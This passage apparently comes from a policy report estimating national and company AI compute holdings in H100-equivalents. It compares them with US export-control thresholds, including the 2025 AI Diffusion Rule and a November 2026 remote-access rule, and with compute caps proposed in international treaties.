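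The Indian state owns little of this. Its two main AI systems, AIRAWAT and PARAM Siddhi-AI, together have 656 A100s, or about 210 H100e. It has also ordered a 1.1-exaflop AI system, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would be about 1,100 H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or half that if it refers to 8-bit.

Researchers, students, start-ups and government bodies can apply to use the chips through an online portal. According to the Indian Institute of Science's Centre for Society and Policy (2026), senior researchers who don't want a subsidy can automatically get up to 5,000 GPU-hours and 50 GPUs. A committee reviews larger or subsidised requests. By November 2025 the mission had allocated 22,754 GPUs to users.

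However, allocation overstates use. Rhodium Group found that nearly 80% of the mission's GPUs sit idle, according to Financial Express. ANI reports that the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026, about a year's output from 1,060 chips. That figure probably leaves out the largest model-building projects, because by November 2025 the mission had already committed 4.4 billion rupees in subsidies, enough to pay the full price of 29 million hours on high-end chips. Even so, an official told Business Standard that India has "not enough uptake of GPUs", and the government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell their spare capacity to customers worldwide. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will buy five years of chip time in advance so that suppliers no longer depend on finding users.

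### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is closer to what people usually mean by a national computer. The government pays for the machines, universities run them, and selected users get free time on them. The official guide *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200s in Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and 1,024 Intel Max 1550s in Dawn, at the University of Cambridge. A GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation, and another government page, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), calls Isambard-AI's chips H100s. The two machines total about 6,300 H100e. Neither had grown by April 2026, according to a minister's answer to Parliament, published as the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

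A third machine, Zenith, opened at Cambridge in June 2026 with AMD's MI355X chips. Its full specifications were not public at the launch, according to ServerNews' *В Кембриджском университете запущен AMD-суперкомпьютер Zenith*, so its size has to come from the government's promise to raise Cambridge's capacity sixfold. The promise appears in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*:

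- Dawn: 1,024 × 0.85 = 870 H100e
- Cambridge after a sixfold increase: 870 × 6 = 5,220 H100e
- Zenith: 5,220 − 870 = 4,350 H100e, or about 1,700 MI355Xs

The project cost about $48 million, or $28,000 per chip including servers. That is cheap for a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the estimate may be too high. If it is right, the AIRR's total would be about 10,700 H100e. In August 2026 Cambridge's user guide still described Zenith as in early access, but the government's current *AI Research Resource* page offers it alongside Isambard-AI.

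Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The usual grants are small, providing 20,000 GPU-hours over three months, which is enough to run about nine chips continuously. A route for larger projects, which closed in January 2026, offered up to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, enough for about 34 chips.

The UK has promised to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) measures this from the programme's size when the plan appeared in 2025. If the starting point is Isambard-AI and Dawn, the target is about 126,000 H100e. The government also plans a supercomputer in Edinburgh, though Labour and its Conservative predecessors have argued over the funding. The UK Atomic Energy Authority will own Sunrise, a separate project, and Cambridge will operate it, according to ITPro's *The United Kingdom has the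 talent, research excellence and ambition*, which described it in June as under construction.

### The European Union

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, has four large machines with AI chips.

- JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 GH200s, or 24,000 H100e.
- MareNostrum 5 in Spain has 4,480 H100s.
- Leonardo in Italy has 13,824 A100s, or about 4,400 H100e.
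- LUMI in Finland has 11,912 MI250Xs, or about 2,300 H100e.

Together the machines come to about 35,000 H100e, more than two-thirds of it in JUPITER. LUMI has almost three times as many GPUs as MareNostrum 5 but about half the computing power when measured in H100e, because its MI250X GPUs don't run faster at 8-bit precision. Scientists, public bodies and companies in the participating countries can apply for computing time, and the host countries control part of each machine.

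By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites as "AI factories", which are support centres for start-ups and researchers, each built around a supercomputer. Several use the machines listed above, so adding the AI factories to EuroHPC's supercomputers would count JUPITER and LUMI twice. Some of the centres will get new systems. EuroHPC has also ordered Alice Recoque, a French machine that will use AMD's MI430X, according to Capacity's *AMD powers 41pc of new TOP500 systems*.

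The planned gigafactories would be far larger. The European Commission wants up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five sites would hold 1.15 million H100e if the chips matched the B200. Private investors would supply much of the money. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, which don't commit anyone to buying chips, and it had not chosen any sites.

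### The US Department of Energy

The Department of Energy's laboratories have the largest installed total of the eight, at about 110,000 H100e. About half of that is Aurora in Illinois, whose 63,744 Intel Max 1550s equal about 54,000 H100e. El Capitan in California adds about 44,000 from its MI300As. Frontier in Tennessee has nearly 38,000 MI250Xs, but they equal only about 7,000 H100e. Perlmutter and Venado together add about 5,000.

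The government controls these machines, but AI developers can't simply take them over. El Capitan mainly runs simulations of nuclear weapons. Scientists compete for time on Aurora and Frontier, mostly for simulations that need 64-bit arithmetic. The machines' high 8-bit ratings are theoretical maximums, and the training software for Aurora's Intel chips is less mature than Nvidia's, so Aurora's H100e figure is probably too high.

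In October 2025 the department announced two systems with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Equinox was to have 10,000 Blackwell chips in the first half of 2026, and Solstice was to have 100,000 later. Together they would add about 250,000 H100e, more than double the existing total. Other planned machines include Discovery at Oak Ridge, which will use the MI430X, according to Capacity. The 250,000 excludes Discovery because no chip count is available for it. Some of the new systems also depend on company money. Under a deal with AMD, companies provide machines and capital and share the computing power with the government.

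### South Korea and Japan

South Korea has announced much more compute than it is known to have bought. In 2025 the government paid for 10,080 B200s and 3,056 H200s in the data centres of the Korean technology companies Naver, NHN and Kakao. Together these chips equal about 26,000 H100e. Universities, start-ups and the teams competing to build a national AI model can use them. Installation was due to continue into 2026.

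In October 2025 Nvidia and the Korean government announced that the country would receive more than 260,000 GPUs. If all were B200s, that would be about 600,000 H100e. But only about 50,000 were for the government's programme. Samsung, SK and Hyundai planned to take up to 50,000 each, and Naver 60,000. The 13,000 chips already ordered seem to be the first part of the government's 50,000, so adding them would count them twice.

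Japan's public machines are smaller. The largest is ABCI 3.0, which a state research institute opened in January 2025 with 6,128 H200s for researchers and companies in Japan. Three other public systems (ABCI-Q, Miyabi and TSUBAME4.0) bring the total to about 10,000 H100e. RIKEN, another state institute, ordered 2,140 Blackwell chips for 2026, or about 5,000 H100e. It is also developing a successor to its Fugaku supercomputer for about 2030.

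The Japanese government also subsidises private clouds. By mid-2025, SoftBank had bought more than 10,000 GPUs, equal to about 14,000 H100e, partly with state money. Japan's total of 10,000 excludes these chips because SoftBank owns them and decides who uses them. Including them would more than double the total.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In the two Gulf states, planned compute far exceeds what is known to be running. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the ruling family, is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. By the power method, 1 gigawatt could support up to 1.2 million H100e, or about 700,000 if much of the power goes to cooling and buildings. The first 200 megawatts, due in 2026, would hold about 140,000 to 240,000 H100e. In November 2025, the US government authorised G42 to import the equivalent of 35,000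 GB300s, each as fast as a B300. That is about 88,000 H100e, between a third and two-thirds of what the first 200 megawatts could hold.

The firmest figure for AI chips installed in the UAE covers those owned by a foreign company, Microsoft. It said in late 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there (about 7,000 H100e) and had licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 (about 19,000 H100e). G42 had published no comparable inventory of its own chips in the country.

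Saudi Arabia's programme is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025. Humain first ordered 18,000 GB300s (about 45,000 H100e). By November 2025 it was planning to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips (about 1.5 million H100e) within three years. The plan covers sites in both Saudi Arabia and the United States, so it is unclear how many of the chips would be in Saudi Arabia. Humain had also announced a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI and a site for up to 150,000 AI chips with Amazon. Some or all of the chips for those projects may be included in the 600,000.

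The largest known installation in Saudi Arabia in 2025 had about 19,000 chips from the US company Groq, equal to about 7,000 H100e by peak 8-bit speed. But Groq designed the chips for inference, and each has so little memory that this figure is almost useless for estimating training capacity.

### Announced, shared and foreign-owned chips

India has announced more GPUs than it holds. In February 2026 Digital India, a government programme, reported that the country would add 20,000 GPUs to its 38,000 within weeks. ServerNews' *Власти Индии закупят ещё 20 тыс. ускорителей NVIDIA* reported that deployment would take six months. By June, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* reported a total of 62,000 and a plan for 200,000, but the official figure for that month was a little over 45,000.

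The head of the IndiaAI Mission expected about 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. India will probably fall well short of that target, since a round of only 10,000 was under way in October and the government cut the mission's allocation for the year to March 2026 from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion. A cautious count would include a chip only after the operator says it is in service.

A second error is to count the same chip for both a government and a company. Yotta is an approved IndiaAI supplier and also promotes its own cloud of more than 20,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, which would be about 50,000 H100e. ServerNews presents that cloud as part of Nvidia's cooperation with the mission. Some of Yotta's chips may be in both its own total and IndiaAI's, but neither announcement shows how many. The line between government and company holdings is also blurred in Europe, where Capacity reports that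 AMD cites a machine belonging to Eni, an Italian energy company, as an example of "sovereign" AI infrastructure. Listing owners and users separately, as Epoch AI does for companies, would avoid this double counting.

Foreign-owned data centres can distort a national total even more. Computer Weekly reports that the US company CoreWeave is building a 500-megawatt AI cloud in Scotland. At that size it could hold more than 300,000 H100e, about thirty times the AIRR's estimated capacity. In India, according to Rhodium Group's figures in Financial Express, hyperscalers lease about 60% of data-centre capacity, while centres that only Indian organisations use account for less than 13%. These percentages cover all computing, not just AI, but they show that a country's total can be a poor guide to what its own institutions control.

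Whether to include such sites depends on the purpose of the count. Chips in Scotland are under British jurisdiction, so an inspector enforcing a rule in Britain would need to know about them. A count of the compute the British government could assign to its own researchers should exclude them. Either way, the chips belong in CoreWeave's total.

### Installed and planned totals

Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, about nine times the installed total of all eight programmes. Even the Department of Energy had less than 5% as much as Meta. The comparison slightly favours the programmes, because some of their figures are from 2026 and Meta has kept buying since then. If G42 and Humain have received all the chips the US authorised in November 2025, 35,000 GB300s or equivalent each, the programmes' combined total rises to about 430,000 H100e, which is still less than xAI had at the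 end of 2025.

The planned column gives each programme's intended total size, except where it says "extra". Chips are assumed to be Blackwell-class where an announcement doesn't specify a model.

| Programme | Main owners of the chips | Installed (H100e) | Share of Meta's fleet | Planned (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | Mostly the US government | about 110,000 | 4.8% | 250,000 extra |
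| IndiaAI Mission | Private Indian cloud companies | about 50,000 (onboarded) | 2.2% | 200,000–460,000 (200,000 GPUs) |
| EuroHPC | EU and participating countries | about 35,000 | 1.5% | 1.15 million extra (gigafactories) |
| South Korea | Government-funded, hosted by companies | about 26,000 (some still being installed) | 1.1% | 115,000 public, 600,000 with companies |
| UK AI Research Resource | Publicly funded, run by universities | about 10,700 | 0.5% | 126,000 by 2030 |
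| Japan | Public institutes and universities | about 10,000 | 0.4% | 5,000 extra |
| United Arab Emirates | Microsoft (G42's own total unknown) | about 7,000 | 0.3% | 0.7–1.2 million (Stargate UAE) |
| Saudi Arabia | Groq and Saudi partners | about 7,000 (inference only) | 0.3% | 1.5 million (partly in the US) |

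## How do national holdings compare with the limits in US export rules?

India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia would probably all have exceeded the country limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US published in January 2025 but never enforced. That limit would have let most countries import about 50,000 H100e over three years. The rule that replaced it in November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than about 758 H100e, but it sets no limit on a country's total.

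US export rules contain the only limits on national compute that a government has written into law. They apply to imports and to services for foreign customers, not to a country's total stock.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) explains that the requirement covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of an H100's, and some slower ones. It sorted countries into three tiers:

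- Eighteen allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the UK and ten EU members, could generally import chips without limit.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not import them.
- All other countries could import them up to a fixed allocation. India, the Gulf states and all of Southeast Asia except Cambodia and Burma were in this tier.

For the middle tier, BIS would normally approve licences until the country had used up its allocation. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the allocation as 790 million TPP per country, which covered the period to the end of 2027:

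- 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 49,900 H100s
- 790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 21,900 B200s

A government that made certain commitments to the US could get up to twice the basic allocation, or about 99,800 H100s. Even the basic allocation was enough for frontier training at the time. If a country put all of it into one cluster, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about four months at 50% utilisation.

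Small orders were exempt. Any one buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, the equivalent of 1,700 H100s or about 750 B200s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Indian cloud company E2E Networks could have imported all the compute it offered in the IndiaAI Mission's first round (about 1,040 H100e) under this exemption.

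Approved operators had much larger quotas. A company based outside the embargoed countries could apply for "national" status, which let it install up to 320,000 advanced chips in a particular country over two years, according to the White House. Companies from the US and some allied countries could instead apply for "universal" status, which let them build almost anywhere if they kept at least 75% of their chips in the US and partner countries and no more than 7% in any one other country. For a company with Microsoft's fleet of just under 3.5 million H100e, 7% is about 245,000 H100e, almost five times such a country's basic allocation.

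The allocation therefore applied only to buyers without approved status. A middle-tier country could have hosted several hundred thousand H100e if approved companies owned most of them.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that shortly before that date, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would issue a replacement. The allocations stayed in the regulations for another 18 months but did not stop any shipments.

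US officials drafted one replacement in March 2026, with thresholds at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips, and then withdrew it. A limit on the number of chips is easier to understand than one in TPP, but it lets buyers get more compute by choosing faster chips. For example, 200,000 B300s amount to about 500,000 H100e, or about 2.5 times as much compute as the same number of H100s.

### The rule of November 2026

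The current rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and targets Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. BIS says these companies could use the computing power to train models that help with weapons development or cyber-espionage.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP:

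- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758 H100s or H200s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333 B200s

Press reports of the threshold differ because of rounding and the choice of chip. ChinaTalk gives about 760 H100s, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750. The threshold is equivalent to less than half as many Blackwell chips.

At $25,000 to $32,000 each, 758 H100s would cost about $19 million to $24 million. They would take 21 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, so the threshold is far below what frontier training requires. ChinaTalk points out that it is also low enough to cover large inference services, which Chinese companies would need to serve many users with a copied or stolen model.

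An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centres" that work as a single pool. It also counts access through intermediaries. The rule can cover chips that are already installed, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers needs authorisation if it later rents them to a Chinese company. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

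Some small operators below the 12 million TPP threshold may still need a licence. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that a 2023 control already applies when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. On that reading, an operator with 100 H100s that rents 60 of them to a Chinese firm could need a licence, although the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

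The second part of the rule now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of smuggling higher. Exports to about 40 other countries already needed one, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In the five new countries, shipments to buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier reports them. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless everyone involved is on a preapproved list, according to Holland & Knight.

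These provisions set thresholds at which regulation applies, but none sets a maximum for a country. The 2025 allocation, however, was close to a compute cap for buyers without approved status.

### A quota on direct sales to China

One numerical limit on a country's imports is in force, and it applies to China. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) set a more lenient policy for US exports of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200's TPP of about 36,000 is too high.

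One of the conditions, also set out in the Federal Register, is that a product's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. This limit rises and falls with US shipments, so it has no fixed equivalent in H100e. It has hardly been tested, because Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200.

### India and the Gulf states

The table compares the size of national programmes with the basic allocation of 49,900 H100e, although purchases by approved operators would not have counted towards that limit. The last column shows whether the November 2026 rule and the older controls require a licence because of the destination.

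| Holding or plan | Size (H100e) | Multiple of the 2025 allocation | Licence by destination in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, onboarded | about 50,000 | 1 | No |
| IndiaAI Mission, 200,000 GPUs planned | 200,000–460,000 | 4–9 | No |
| G42 (UAE), imports authorised in 2025 | about 88,000 | 1.8 | Yes, unless all parties are preapproved |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | 140,000–240,000 | 3–5 | Yes, unless all parties are preapproved |
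| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | 0.7–1.2 million | 14–24 | Yes, unless all parties are preapproved |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia), imports authorised in 2025 | about 88,000 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Humain, planned (partly in the US) | 1.5 million | up to 30 | Yes |
| Johor (Malaysia) and Batam (Indonesia), added January–October 2026 | about 700,000 | 7 (both countries' allocations combined) | Yes, unless the buyer has US headquarters |

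India would have come close to its allocation in 2026. Companies had already installed 14,461 of the chips they offered in the IndiaAI Mission's first round, equal to about 12,000 or 13,000 H100e, and most of these probably arrived before the rule would have applied. That leaves roughly 33,000 to 44,000 H100e of later imports. Yotta's own cloud of about 50,000 H100e would have taken India past the limit, even if it included all 8,192 B200s that Yotta offered to the mission. Yotta could have applied for approved status, but a smaller company needing more than 1,700 H100s a year would have had to compete for what was left of the allocation.

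India's national programme could have been at its limit under the earlier rule, but the November 2026 rule would barely affect it. The new rule adds no licence requirement for shipments to India, and its 12 million TPP threshold would apply to an Indian data centre only if the centre served customers from China or another embargoed country.

The Gulf states would have reached the 2025 limit sooner. The US authorised the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain in November 2025, six months after BIS stopped enforcing the rule. Either authorisation would have used up a basic allocation but fitted within a doubled one.

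Stargate UAE's first phase would have exceeded even a doubled allocation. It would have fitted within the 320,000-chip quota of a national approved operator, but the full one-gigawatt site would have needed at least twice that quota if the quota's chips are counted as H100s. Oracle, which is due to operate the site with OpenAI, could have brought in only about 70,000 H100e as a universal operator, since its limit would have been 7% of a fleet of just over 1 million H100e.

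If the steps in the March 2026 draft applied to a project's total, G42's 35,000 authorised chips would have been between the first step and the second. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt, at about 290,000 to 480,000 Blackwell chips, and Humain's 600,000 chips would both have been above the highest step. Under the November rule, whether the Gulf projects go ahead at full scale depends on licences and preapproval rather than on size alone, and US officials have wide discretion over both.

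### Southeast Asia

In Southeast Asia, the November rule restricts existing data centres as well as planned ones. The Johor and Batam sites that added 700,000 H100e in ten months probably serve Chinese tenants. By ChinaTalk's count, three Johor sites have about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and Oracle's Batam site has most of the rest.

If Johor received a similar share of the new capacity, Malaysia added about 660,000 H100e, or 13 times its three-year allocation. Indonesia would have added about 40,000, within its own allocation, and Oracle could have supplied much of that as an approved operator. The 2025 rule would therefore have severely limited Malaysia but might not have affected Indonesia.

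ByteDance and Alibaba's applications for 1.12 million H200s show how the two approaches differ. The chips were for the companies' own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, whose basic allocations total only 150,000 H100e. BIS returned the applications without a decision. It could do so without a country limit because sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad have required a licence since November 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes that BIS confirmed this requirement in May 2026. The requirement clearly covered chips a Chinese company bought, but few people in the industry thought it also covered chips the company rented.

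China's rented pool of about 1.2 million H100e is roughly 1,600 times the new threshold. That total doesn't violate the rules by itself, because the threshold applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres. A Chinese company could still rent up to 758 H100e at each of many unconnected sites. It might serve users that way, but it would have trouble training one large model, because connecting the sites would make them linked data centres.

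### Why limit countries that aren't the target?

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips when the US controlled only sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an article by trade lawyers. Chinese companies couldn't buy the chips, but it appeared that they could legally rent them in those countries, and some were probably smuggled into China. The case for controlling sales to third countries begins with these workarounds.

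A country allocation limits both rental to Chinese firms and smuggling without anyone having to identify the final user. If Malaysia can import only 50,000 H100e outside the approved operators, no more than 50,000 can be rented to Chinese firms or smuggled from that part of its supply. The burden falls mostly on buyers who have nothing to do with China. The November rule is meant to spare them by restricting compute according to who uses it, but this works only if suppliers and data centres can find out who their customers' customers are.

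Chip and technology companies criticised the AI Diffusion Rule before it was published, and many importing countries disliked it too. The European Commission complained that it divided the EU, since 17 member states were outside the top tier. A gigafactory in Poland with 100,000 B200-class chips would have needed more than four times the country's allocation, while the same project in Germany would have faced no limit. The rule offered larger quotas to approved operators and to governments that made commitments, but countries outside the top tier would still have needed US permission for projects their neighbours could build without it. When BIS dropped the rule, it gave the damage to diplomatic relations as one of its reasons.

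The November rule treats far fewer countries differently, but in the five added to the licence list it gives American companies an advantage over local ones. A Malaysian operator needs a licence for chips that a US competitor can import with only a monthly report from the supplier. The likely justification is that the US government can investigate and punish American companies more easily. That is true, but prosecutors' allegations about staff at Supermicro, a US company, suggest that smuggling can happen at American companies too. Malaysia has responded with its own monitoring. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA.

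Another objection is that restrictions will push importing countries towards Huawei. For now, Huawei has few chips to export. The highest estimate of its 2026 output is about 1.3 million H100e, and nearly all of its chips seem to stay in China. The objection could become stronger if Huawei makes more chips, especially for countries that mainly want them for inference.

### Disputes over the November rule

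Data centre operators' most immediate objection is the paperwork. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need about who owns their customers and how those customers use the compute. The law firm also finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day transition. If a data centre can't or won't answer a supplier's questions, the supplier must presume that the licence requirement applies.

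According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects only about a hundred extra licence applications a year. This suggests that few operators will need a licence, but many more will have to collect records showing that they don't need one.

BIS may also lack the legal power to regulate computing services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power wasn't subject to export controls, because the provider didn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its authority over such services, which makes it harder to argue that it already had that authority.

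BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of existing controls on chips destined for Chinese companies, and the rule's licence requirement formally applies to the chips and the servers that contain them. That argument is easier to accept for a new shipment to a data centre with a known Chinese tenant than for chips that have been abroad for years. Lawyers writing in National Law Review object most strongly to BIS's claim that the 2023 control already covered some of these rentals. Holland & Knight report that BIS wants companies that read the control more narrowly to disclose their own violations.

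Supporters of the rule worry more about what it leaves out. ChinaTalk notes that it doesn't cover data centres inside the US, so a Chinese firm could rent compute in Virginia, but expects BIS to clarify this. The rule also exempts compute used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or posts to show users. This exemption could matter a great deal in Johor, where DayOne runs the two largest sites. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, and ByteDance's TikTok depends on a recommender system. The same chips can also train a language model, so an inspector would have to know what they were running to tell whether the exemption applied.

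Enforcement is also uncertain. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but Commerce has to apply it, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement within the government. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce it strictly. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation for diverting chips, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of chips from Nvidia and at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia. That capacity could power about 33,000 Blackwell chips at 2,090 watts each, roughly a hundred times the new threshold.

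## How far do company and national holdings exceed the caps proposed in treaties?

The chips OpenAI was using in December 2025 could have done 10^24 FLOP, the most that the MIRI agreement would allow in one training run, in about 10 minutes. They could have done 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps, in about a week. These figures measure how easily an owner could exceed a cap. They don't show that OpenAI's holdings would break a treaty, because the proposals limit runs, clusters and running models, and none limits how many chips an owner may have.

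### Fleets compared with cluster limits

Google's 5 million H100e are about 310,000 times the 16 H100e that the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored. Under the agreement, as Scher and colleagues describe it, large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands as long as inspectors monitored them, so exceeding the threshold wouldn't in itself require Google to give up its chips. Google couldn't avoid inspection by dividing its fleet into small clusters, because the text forbids breaking up clusters to evade the rule. The ratio therefore shows only that practically the whole fleet would be under inspection, which would also be true for a company a hundredth the size.

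Google's fleet also equals about 50 clusters at Anthony Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100 if the limit refers to 8-bit speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list this as a limit on processing speed, but Aguirre's own text, Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, applies it only to the rate at which a model computes its outputs. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, that rate is roughly the speed of the cluster if it is running a single model steadily.

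Google could therefore run about 50 separate models at the limit, or any number of models below it. If it connected all its chips to run one AI system, it would exceed the limit about fiftyfold. The limit wouldn't stop Google from training on a faster cluster if the run stayed below 10^27 FLOP. However, any cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing.

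*A Narrow Path* proposes a lower speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. If the limit applies to each cluster, it should be compared with single sites. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, about 46 times the limit. Europe's JUPITER supercomputer has 24,000 H100e, more than twice the limit, and Britain's Isambard-AI is at about half the limit. Without exemptions, the limit would prohibit JUPITER, one of the largest public research machines, as well as the companies' campuses.

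### How long each fleet would take

The time a fleet needs for a run is:

seconds = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of H100e × 9.89 × 10^14)

The last number is the speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. For OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e:

- 1.74 million × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.72 × 10^21 FLOP/s
- 10^24 ÷ (1.72 × 10^21) = about 580 seconds, or just under 10 minutes
- 10^27 ÷ (1.72 × 10^21) = about 580,000 seconds, or 6.7 days

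The table applies the same calculation to other fleets, as if each could put all its chips on one run.

| Fleet | H100e | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, chips owned, end of 2025 | 4.98 million | 3.4 minutes | 34 minutes | 2.4 days |
| OpenAI, chips used, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 10 minutes | 1.6 hours | 6.7 days |
| China, all sources, November 2026 | about 6 million | 3 minutes | 28 minutes | 2 days |
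| China, legal imports and Huawei chips, end of 2025 | 1.12 million | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 10 days |
| IndiaAI Mission, onboarded, 2026 | about 50,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 234 days |
| UK AI Research Resource, 2026 | about 10,700 | 26 hours | 11 days | 3 years |
| Cluster at the US licensing threshold | 758 | 15 days | 154 days | 42 years |
| Largest unmonitored cluster in the MIRI agreement | 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |

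Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would let developers exceed 10^25 FLOP with a licence, so in those proposals that figure is a licensing threshold rather than a cap.

China's two rows differ more than fivefold, but even the smaller fleet would reach 10^27 FLOP in less than two weeks. These times assume the country's chips were pooled, though they belong to many competing companies. For comparison, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All the AI chips running worldwide at that time would together have needed 16 to 24 hours to reach 10^27 FLOP.

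For national programmes, the choice of cap matters much more. A programme with 40,000 H100e, a size between the EU's and India's, could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 7 hours using all its chips, but would need about 290 days to reach a cap of 10^27.

A run of 290 days is also close to the longest that makes sense while algorithms are improving. An owner who starts later loses computing time but can use better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and the owner keeps the same chips, waiting pays off for any planned run longer than 1 ÷ ln 3 = 0.91 years, or about 330 days. Epoch AI's model of this trade-off also includes cheaper hardware and growing budgets, both of which make long runs less attractive. Britain's machines would need three years to perform 10^27 FLOP, well over the 330 days. If the MIRI agreement stopped research on algorithms,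 however, slow runs would become more worthwhile because owners would have less reason to wait.

The 758 H100s at the US licensing threshold would reach 10^24 FLOP in 15 days. A Chinese company could rent just under that number abroad, stay below the threshold, and still exceed MIRI's cap in about two weeks. According to Epoch AI, cloud providers often rent customers hundreds or a few thousand GPUs for weeks to months, which is enough for a run of about 10^24 FLOP and costs up to tens of millions of dollars.

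### The largest known training runs

Developers had exceeded the lowest cap many times before MIRI proposed it. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, had recommended the same global cap and described it as around the size of ChatGPT. The table compares some later models with that cap and the cap of 10^27. The estimates for the Claude and Grok models come from Epoch AI, and those for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b from Scher and colleagues.

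| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^24 | Share of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 | 0.3% |
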